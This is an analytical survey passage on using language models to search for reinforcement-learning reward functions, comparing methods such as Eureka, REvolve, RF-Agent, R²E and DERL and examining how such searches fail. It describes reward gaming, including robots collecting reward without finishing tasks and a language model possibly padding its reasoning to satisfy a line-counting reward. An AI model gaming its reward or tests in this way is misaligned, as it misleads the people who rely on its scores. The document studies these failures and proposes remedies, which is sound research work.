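Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that Eureka isn't an evolutionary algorithm, because it keeps no population and never combines two rewards. In each round, Eureka discards 15 of the 16 candidates, including any that are poor overall but contain one excellent term.

Eureka can also continue from a worse reward than one it has already found. If the best rewards of three successive rounds score 5, 7 and 4, the fourth round starts from the reward that scored 4. The search keeps the reward that scored 7 and can return it at the end, but no longer includes it in GPT-4's prompt.

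Eureka selects and varies rewards, so it counts as evolution under a broad definition, though only a minimal form. Having a single parent does not rule it out, because evolution strategies, the family of algorithms that includes CMA-ES, have long had single-parent versions. For an engineer, it matters more whether keeping several parents finds better rewards with the same number of training runs.

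### Populations and human judges

REvolve keeps several separate populations of reward functions, called islands. GPT-4 creates each new reward by changing one term of a parent or combining the best terms of two parents from the same island. The new reward joins the island if its fitness is at least the island's average. Rewards occasionally move between islands. This setup preserves different designs for longer. REvolve tests as many candidates per round as Eureka does.

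Using language models to write the reward variants also lets people supply the fitness score. Hazra and colleagues point out that someone who could write a good fitness measure for a task such as driving could probably write a good reward too. But people can often recognize good driving without being able to define it. In REvolve, human judges watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one. The Elo system, best known from chess, turns these choices into fitness scores. The judges also tick boxes to show what was good and what needs work, and GPT-4 uses this feedback when it revises the reward.

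Agents trained on REvolve's rewards did better than those trained on Eureka's in simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. Eureka can use human comments too. Ma and colleagues replaced its automatic feedback with a person's written comments about a running humanoid, then asked 20 people to compare the resulting robot with the one from the original search. Most preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran a little slower and would have been rejected by a search that selected only for speed.

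### A tree of rewards

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores every reward function in a tree, where each one branches from the one it revises. This keeps the revisions that turned a poor reward function into a good one available to the language model, whereas an evolving population loses that history when it drops the poor reward function.

To decide which reward to revise next, RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances good results against neglected options. Starting at the top of the tree, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of:

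quality + λ × ( √(2 ln(parent visits + 1) / branch visits) + predicted promise )

Quality is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects the fitness of the rewards in the branch. The square root is large for branches that the search has rarely visited. The language model supplies the predicted promise by estimating whether a reward could produce expert behaviour. This estimate helps on hard tasks, where early rewards often all score zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

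Suppose a parent has had 10 visits. One of its branches has a quality of 0.8 after 8 visits, another has 0.5 after one visit, and both look equally promising. With λ at 0.5, their values without the promise term are 1.19 and 1.59, so the search chooses the less-visited branch. With λ at 0.1, the values are 0.88 and 0.72, so it chooses the higher-quality one.

The language model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the terms, change their weights, borrow from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason from the reward's ancestors, or write a deliberately different reward. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on 17 robot tasks.

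### Five elites and three roles

R²E, from October 2026, keeps the five best rewards found so far in any round. After a first round without roles, it gives the language model one of three sets of instructions:

- The Explorer sees the best reward and another from the pool, and writes something that departs from both.
- The Guardian sees only the best reward, and makes it more stable without changing its basic logic.
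- The Evolver also sees the best reward and another from the pool, but combines and varies them.

The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round, then 8, 4 and finally none. The other two roles share the rest equally.

Chang and colleagues compared R²E with its predecessors on six simulated robot tasks. Every method used the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and a similar budget. On their scale, 0 is the score of a sparse reward, which is given only for success at the task, and 1 is the score of the human-written reward. The single-task rows below show their raw results converted to this scale.

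| Task | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | R²E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 1.05 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Flying robot hovering | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Allegro hand turning an object | 1.70 | 1.94 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| Robot arm opening a drawer | 3.10 | 5.87 | 6.63 | 8.13 |
| Shadow hand turning an object | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
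| Reported average | 1.46 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| Average without the drawer | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.36 |

The drawer task has a large effect on the averages. The human-written reward scored 0.123 on it, so R²E's perfect score of 1 counts as 8.13 on this scale. Without the drawer task, the methods keep the same order but are much closer together. REvolve's reported average seems to be wrong, since its six results average 1.97.

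In Chang and colleagues' tests, Eureka scored lower than the human-written reward with the Shadow hand (4.93 against 6.94) and very slightly lower on following speed commands. In their own tests, Ma and colleagues had found that Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on both tasks, but they used a different language model and ran five searches per task, whereas Chang and colleagues allowed 80 candidates in all.

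REvolve was at a disadvantage because Chang and colleagues ran its automatic version, with the simulator's scores in place of human judgements. The comparison therefore tests REvolve's islands and recombination, but not its use of human judges. However, these tasks have clear measures of success, so human judges would have added less than in driving.

The choice of language model may affect the comparison with human designers. GPT-4's training data ended at about the time the first of these benchmarks came out, so it probably contained little about them. Qwen3-Max is years newer, and its training data may include the human-written rewards and perhaps Eureka's too. This wouldn't explain why one method beat another, since all the methods used the same model.

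R²E's lead over RF-Agent depends on its changing mix of roles. With a fixed mix of 5 Explorers, 5 Guardians and 6 Evolvers, it scored 6.58 on the ant, 0.82 on the drawer and 20.7 with the Allegro hand. RF-Agent scored 6.72, 0.82 and 20.4.

Pool size also matters. R²E did worse when it had only the previous round's winner to work from, as in Eureka, and also when the pool was large. The ant scored 7.3 with a pool of 5 and 3.8 with a pool of 16. With only 80 candidates to test, a large pool lets too many mediocre rewards become parents.

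### One reward over five rounds

Chang and colleagues print a reward's code at four stages of a search. The task is to lift a pot by its two handles and move it to a target position. In this table, d is the total distance from the hands to the handles, g is the distance from the pot to the target, u is the pot's upward speed, v is its total speed including rotation, and s is the difference between the two hands' distances from their handles.

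| Term | Round 1, no role | By round 3, Explorer | Round 4, Guardian | Round 5, Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands near handles | e^(−d) | e^(−8d) | 1.2 e^(−6d) | 1.3 e^(−5d) × (1 − tanh 3d) |
| Pot near target | 2 e^(−10g) | 2 e^(−5g) | 2 e^(−4g) | 1.8 e^(−6g), mostly near target height |
| Pot rising, below target | – | 2u | 1.2u, with u capped at 1 | 0.84u, with u capped at 1 |
| Pot still | 0.5 e^(−2v) | 1.5 e^(−4v), if g < 0.2 | 1.2 e^(−3v), if g < 0.25 | 1.4 e^(−4v), if g < 0.22 and lifted |
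| Hands equally close | – | 0.5 e^(−6s) | 0.6 e^(−5s) | 0.5 e^(−6s) |
| "Efficiency" | – | – | – | 0.4 e^(−2.5d), if d < 0.25 |

The robot never succeeded in round 1, and the reward formula may explain why. If the pot rests 0.4 units below the target, the target term gives 0.04 per step and the stillness term gives 0.5. Lifting the pot at a speed of 0.5 cuts the stillness reward to 0.18 and adds almost no target reward until the pot is close to the target, so a learner that hasn't yet reached the target has little reason to lift.

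The Explorer's version fixes both problems. The target term now gives 0.27 at the same distance, and the stillness term gives a reward only near the target. But the new term for rising rewards upward movement without penalizing downward movement, so a robot could collect it repeatedly by bouncing the pot. The bonus that led the simulated cyclist to ride in circles had a similar flaw. The Guardian's cap limits the rising term to 1.2 per step, well below the 3.2 that the target and stillness terms together give for a still pot at the target.

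Apart from the cap, the Guardian mostly adjusted numbers. It made the rewards fade more slowly with distance, so they guide the agent from farther away. Chang and colleagues report a large jump in performance at this stage. The Guardian also widened the region in which the agent is rewarded for staying still, although they write that it set stricter thresholds.

The Evolver produced the best-performing version by combining this reward with another from the pool that gave credit for closeness to the target mainly once the pot was high enough. For a pot 0.4 units directly below the target, the target term drops from 0.40 to 0.002, so the early incentive to lift comes almost entirely from the term for rising.

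The Evolver's "efficiency" term has a misleading name and code comment. According to the comment, the term discourages unnecessary hand movement once the robot has grasped the pot. But the formula uses the distance from the hands to the handles, so the term is just a second reward for holding on.

### Screening rewards for navigation

EvoNav, from May 2026, is the three-stage search for crowd-navigation rewards that Zhao and colleagues use to save on training.

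The first stage uses 100 recorded scenes with ten robot journeys in each. A simple rule ranks the journeys, putting success above progress and progress above collisions. Each candidate reward also ranks them, by the total reward each journey has collected at each moment. The candidate's score is the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. A population of eight rewards evolves for ten generations using only this score.

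This check can only show whether a reward favours the good journeys in the recordings. A learner may collect reward in a way that no recorded robot tried, so the later stages still have to train policies.

In unpredictable crowds, Eureka's reward did worse than the hand-written one, bringing the robot to its goal in 86.7% of attempts. CARD, another method in which a language model writes rewards, reached 91.4%, about two percentage points below EvoNav. EvoNav's search took 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for CARD. EvoNav used ten times as much language-model text as CARD, but this text cost only 21 cents.

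Despite the improvement, the robot spent 7.7% of its time in pedestrians' predicted paths with EvoNav's reward, up from 4.2% with the hand-written one. The language model received this measure as feedback in the later stages, but the first-stage ranking didn't include it.

Zhao and colleagues also include the reward function that started their search. They describe it as a simple reward for progress, but the code rewards the robot for being far from its starting point in any direction. If this is the version they used, the search did well despite starting from a poor reward.

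### Training the proposer

In all the methods above, a high score can make a reward a parent or put it in the next prompt, but the language model's parameters stay the same. DERL, from December 2025, is the exception because it trains the model that proposes the rewards. Unlike selection, which only keeps good rewards, training makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

The proposer in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* is a small language model with half a billion parameters. It combines a few given measures using numbers and arithmetic, rather than writing free-form code. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, one measure is success, and three others score the agent's steps early, midway and late in the task. The agents that learn from these rewards are also language models.

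In each round, the proposer writes eight rewards, and a separate agent trains on each. The agent's success rate on validation tasks, which it didn't train on, becomes the reward's score. The update then uses this number:

advantage = (score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight scores

Training makes the proposer more likely to write a reward again if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The proposer receives the same instruction every time, without any earlier rewards, so only its parameters carry information from one round to the next. It resembles CMA-ES in this respect.

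In the first round of one search, four rewards scored between 0.85 and 0.90, one scored 0.02 and three scored 0. Some of the failures had unbalanced brackets, and others penalized success. The four good rewards all had advantages close to +1 and the four bad ones close to −1, so the proposer mainly learned to avoid failures. By the fourth round, the average score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87, but the best score had barely changed, from 0.895 to 0.898. The proposer wrote the same reward three times in that round, and its scores ranged from 0.875 to 0.893, so small differences between good rewards were no larger than chance variation.

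The rewards DERL found were still useful. Agents trained with them succeeded 65% of the time on kinds of household task that neither the search nor the agents' training had included, compared with 30% for agents trained with either a plain average of the same four measures or a reward only for success. In a separate test on school mathematics, the trained proposer's rewards improved over seven rounds, while those from the much larger GPT-4o, which saw earlier scores but received no further training, did not.

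Training the proposer takes many agent training runs because each run provides only one score. With eight rewards per round, the searches that started every agent from the same base model needed 40 to 128 runs. On the mathematics problems, four rewards per round worked as well as eight, with half as many runs.

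## How does the search for rewards go wrong?

A search can return a reward function that has an excellent fitness score but is useless. The learner may have found a way to collect reward without doing the task, or the fitness score may measure the wrong thing. A reward function can also perform worse than expected because it suited only one learner, because it scored well by luck, or because the environment has changed since the search.

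### Gaming the reward and gaming the fitness measure

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robot hands that had to open a pair of scissors. A language model included a reward for the scissors being open. The robot learned to hold them slightly open, which earned reward at every step without completing the task.

Selection usually eliminates reward functions that let a robot collect reward without doing the task, because the outer loop scores the robot by its success, not by the reward it collected. Yang and colleagues examined the reward functions that two search methods produced for 20 robot-hand tasks. The robot collected a lot of reward while failing the task under 10.4% of the functions from Eureka and 4.7% of those from URDP, a newer method. Each of these functions wastes a training run, but its low fitness keeps it from being chosen. Singh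 and colleagues' search rejected reward functions that led agents to keep boxes open but eat less for the same reason.

The main remedy is to catch bad rewards sooner. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) trains an agent briefly on each reward, measures both reward and success, and lets the language model revise the code before full training. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent bad rewards instead. They trained agents on rewards with many different weights, used the results from 14 tasks to estimate which terms affect success, and told the language model to leave out the rest. Its rewards for six new tasks reached an average success rate of 0.85 without revision, compared with 0.09 when it had to guess which terms mattered.

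A flaw in the fitness measure is more dangerous, because selection favours the rewards that exploit it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) documents a case with simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Most of the search methods in the study selected rewards by the benchmark's hand-written score, which for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort.

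Two of the researchers watched clips of 67 trained humanoids. Nine had earned more than 75% of the reference score, and they judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs. The researchers then wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores. The measure therefore had a loophole, and any search that found it would have kept the result.

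The raters also gave these humanoids low marks for completing the task, which a robot with an unnatural gait might still do. Their marks averaged 0.10 across all the clips, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.33 from the benchmark. This evidence is limited because both raters worked on the study and the clips came from several search methods, including some that never used the benchmark's score. It shows that behaviour can be bad even when the score is high, but not how much selecting for that score adds to the problem.

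In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One robot did well on the reference score even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did poorly on a second measure designed to reflect what patients would prefer.

That second measure suggests one remedy, which is to keep at least one test out of the search and use it only on the final result. Another is to try to exploit the fitness measure before the search begins. If a hand-written program can score well by rocking in place, the measure needs fixing, and this check takes far less computing than a search.

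Human judges help when the failure is visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark on simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 on tasks such as scratching and feeding, where success depends on forces and contacts that a video doesn't show. An AI model that judges from video doesn't solve this. On the highest-scoring robots, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. Both kinds of judge need the force readings as well as the video.

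Some fitness measures are as hard to write as a reward. Hazra and colleagues argued this about driving, and Ma and colleagues give "running in a stable gait" as another example. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which designs rewards for a racing game, therefore assumes that no fitness function is available during the search. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* has a language model derive the performance measures from a description of the task. This saves work, but an error in a derived measure would misdirect selection just as an error in a human-written one would.

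### Rewards that fit one learner

Selection favours a reward that works with the learner in the inner loop, but that reward may not work with other learners. Sorg's experiment showed that a reward can be specific to a training length. The reward that suited short-lived agents punished them for catching the more valuable fish. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how far the problem extends to other learning settings and algorithms.

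Booth and colleagues used a version of the hungry-thirsty world in which each episode lasts 200 steps and fitness is the number of steps without hunger. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the agents' total fitness during training. They repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate. They also used Q-learning and three deep learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) to test 107 rewards written by people.

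| Learners compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
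| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0 means two rankings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means the two learners put 53.5% of reward pairs in the same order, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. In 1,000 further runs, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

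That difference is clearly real, but the table may exaggerate how much rankings depend on the learner, because chance also reorders rewards, especially when many are about equally good. Ranking them twice with the same learner and different seeds would show how much agreement to expect at best. Some rewards do carry over between learners. The fitness-based reward was the best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C, and the rewards that Zheng and colleagues learned with gradients also helped agents that used a different learning method.

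Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design rewards for the same world. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. On average, each person tried four different rewards.

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting by retraining agents on everyone's rewards with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for at least the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of the three algorithms. One person discarded a reward that produced 138,092 steps without hunger with DDQN and submitted one that produced 1,031.

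The 68% is less striking than it looks, because someone who tried four rewards and submitted one at random would have at most a one-in-four chance of picking the best reward for all three algorithms. The result suggests that a reward's success with a person's own learner was a poor guide to its success with others, but given those odds, it doesn't show that people steadily tuned their rewards to one learner.

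The study also found rewards that fit only some environments. The right policy was optimal under 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One person gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, an agent could earn more by staying at the water and drinking than by going to eat. Most participants had chosen their rewards by judging how good each state was, without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

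More recently, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for reward search, many from published methods, with other methods and on other tasks. Only four clearly helped. The study used one learner per benchmark, so it can't show whether the rewards would work with a different one. But the researchers chose a modest learner for the robot-arm tasks because a stronger one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. An evolved reward's advantage may therefore disappear when the learner improves, as it did for Sorg and colleagues when their agent could plan far enough ahead.

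The direct remedy is to score each reward with several learners and environments. This multiplies the computation required, and a reward that works for all of them may suit each one less well than a reward designed for it alone. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two functions, one that defines the task and another that engineers tune to the learner. Evolutionary searches already do this, since the fitness measure stays the same while the reward varies. An engineer who changes the learner can keep the fitness measure and search for a new reward.

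### The best of many noisy runs

Suppose a search tests 80 reward functions, as a single Eureka search does, and all of them are equally good. Their scores still differ by luck, and the search reports the highest score, which is almost certainly too high.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a short calculation shows by how much. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one score is less than x standard deviations above the true value. The chance that all 80 are below that level is Φ(x)⁸⁰. For x = 2, this is 0.977⁸⁰, or about 0.16, so there is an 84% chance that the top score is more than two standard deviations too high. Averaging over every possible top score gives:

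expected top score = ∫ x × 80 φ(x) Φ(x)⁷⁹ dx ≈ 2.43 standard deviations above the true value

Here φ is the bell curve itself. If every reward really leads to 60% success and luck varies the measured rate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the top-scoring reward should appear to reach about 72%.

| Equally good rewards tested | Expected excess of the top score (standard deviations) |
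|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 80 | 2.43 |
| 400 | 2.97 |

Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the excess. If their true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation q, and luck has standard deviation n, the expected excess among 80 rewards is 2.43 × n² / √(q² + n²). When q and n are equal, this is 1.7n, and half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. When q is three times n, the excess falls to 0.8n.

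Searches often select the highest score more than once. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared ways of dividing 80 candidates into rounds. It scored each candidate by its best checkpoint during training, then each search by its best candidate. The resulting scores are too high, but the comparison is still useful because the inflation is similar for all the divisions.

Retesting the winner with new seeds removes this bias, and five extra runs add only about 6% to a search of 80 runs. Metoyer's finalists lost a large part of their scores when retested, and Chang and colleagues retest R²E's winner for the same reason. But engineers bring back some of the bias if they retest several finalists and report the best result.

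A final retest also can't undo bad choices made during the search. A reward that scored well by chance may have become the parent of the next round, or stayed in a pool of elites for several rounds, while a better one dropped out. Retesting promising parents before varying them would help, but the search could then try fewer new candidates.

### When conditions change

A good reward can become harmful when the world changes. In Bailey's simulations, populations with a fixed reward for picking up coins died out as useless coins became more common. Shielding can hide this danger while inborn behaviour still works.

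Engineers face a similar problem when they move from simulation to a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often raise its score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that selects by this score therefore favours rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty for high motor force.

They tested this with a four-legged robot that had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. The policy from the original Eureka search didn't move forward. For the new version, they asked the language model to include reward terms for safe and smooth movement, and the resulting policy walked at 1.21 metres per second. Neither policy was trained with varied physics, so the improvement probably came from the instruction to write a safer reward.

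These robots did all their learning in simulation, so the failure shows that an unsafe reward produced a policy that didn't transfer. It doesn't show what would happen if a robot kept learning from an old reward in new conditions. Bailey's coin experiment tests that more directly, but in a much simpler world.

One remedy is to vary the conditions during training. Ma and colleagues changed friction, motor strength and other properties of the simulation while the policy trained with the safer reward. The average speed on the real track rose to 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed setup. But when the language model chose the ranges without knowing which values the robot could handle, the conditions varied too much, and 15 of 16 policies moved so jerkily that the researchers counted their speed as zero.

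An easier check is to collect recordings in the new conditions and see whether the reward still ranks successes above failures. Yang and colleagues did this for three real robot tasks, with 25 successes and 25 failures in each. Rewards that a language model wrote without their causal method ranked the success above the failure in about 54% of pairs, compared with about 96% for rewards written with it. A reward that ranks successes above failures no better than chance clearly needs replacing, though good rankings don't guarantee good learning.

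### Fifty rewards for school mathematics

Reward search is also used to train language models. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used it to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the school math word problems in GSM8K. In each of five rounds, a larger model, Kimi K2, was given a ranking of the earlier rewards and wrote ten new ones. The small model trained on each reward for 500 steps. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

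Each candidate reward was added to three fixed rewards. Two of these checked that the model put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The third checked the answer, giving 3 for an exact match, smaller amounts for near misses, −1.5 for a wrong number and −2.5 for no readable number.

The top candidate counts the lines of reasoning. It gives 3 for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one, and −1 if the reasoning section is missing. It ignores whether the answer is right, but correctness still matters because the fixed rewards add 3 for a correct answer and subtract 1.5 for a wrong one. Leaving out the formatting rewards, a correct answer with one line of reasoning gets 1 + 3 = 4, while a wrong answer with three lines gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

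| Rewards added to the three fixed ones | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.609 | 0.438 |
| Line counting | 0.787 | 0.649 |
| Five good rewards, one from each round | 0.795 | 0.660 |
| Five drawn at random | 0.047 | 0.024 |

Accuracy is the share of the 1,319 test questions that the model answered correctly in the required format. F1 combines precision (the share of readable answers that were correct) with recall, which here is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and unreadable ones. Ahmadi and colleagues chose F1 to balance correctness against formatting. But with these definitions, a wrong answer and an unreadable answer lower it equally, and it reduces to:

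F1 = 2 × accuracy / (1 + accuracy)

F1 therefore ranks the rewards in the same order as accuracy but gives higher numbers. An F1 of 0.787 means that the model answered about 65% of the questions correctly.

Some of the improvement could come from better formatting. When Ahmadi and colleagues also accepted answers outside the required markers, the score of a model trained with the top three candidate rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, about the same as the models trained with five or more. The line-counting model's score rose only from 64.9% to 66.9%. They don't report this more lenient score for training with the fixed rewards alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain over the fixed rewards came from better mathematics.

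The random draw is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that ranked feedback drives the gain, because it was a single draw and happened to include a reward that had scored only 0.059 alone. That reward gave a large bonus for correct answers with very little reasoning, so the model learned to guess after writing almost no reasoning. Only three of the 50 rewards were this bad, and about 72% of random draws of five would contain none of them. The result shows that one bad reward can ruin a combination, even when the fixed rewards check the answers. To test the feedback, the researchers would need to compare their search with one in which Kimi K2 wrote 50 rewards without seeing any scores.

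The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. But each round had ten rewards, so replacing one ordinary reward with the disastrous one would lower a round's average by about 0.055, more than the whole rise.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used the test questions to rank the rewards and guide later rounds of the search, then reported the final scores on the same questions. The winning scores are therefore probably too high. They could have held back some of the 7,473 training questions for ranking and used the test questions only once, at the end.

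Luck is unlikely to explain the entire gain. Ahmadi and colleagues trained the combination of one reward from each round with three seeds and got F1 scores of 0.795, 0.789 and 0.771 (standard deviation 0.013). If single rewards varied by the same amount, the best of 50 equally good ones would score about 0.03 too high by chance, far less than the 0.178 gap between line counting and the fixed rewards. But they ran line counting and the fixed rewards only once each, and new seeds can't correct for choosing rewards on the test questions.

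Ahmadi and colleagues also checked whether the model was padding its reasoning to satisfy the line counter. The model wrote 6.1 lines on average, twice as many as it needed for the full reward. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). They conclude that the evidence doesn't support the simplest kind of padding, in which the model adds empty lines, but that subtler kinds remain possible.

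This is a weak test because the reward's code ignores empty lines. To earn the reward, a model would have to add filler text or break one sentence into three lines. Longer problems also need more lines, so the comparison between right and wrong answers partly reflects which problems the model could solve.

The training method gives a better reason to doubt that the model kept padding. It compares four answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once all four have at least three lines, the line counter adds 3 to each score and no longer affects learning. By the end of training, about 90% of the model's answers had three lines or more.

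The reward may have helped early on by getting the model to write out its steps, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Counting the lines written by a model trained on the fixed rewards alone would show whether rewarding line count changed the reasoning. Giving a reward of 3 for a reasoning section of any length would show whether the number of lines mattered.
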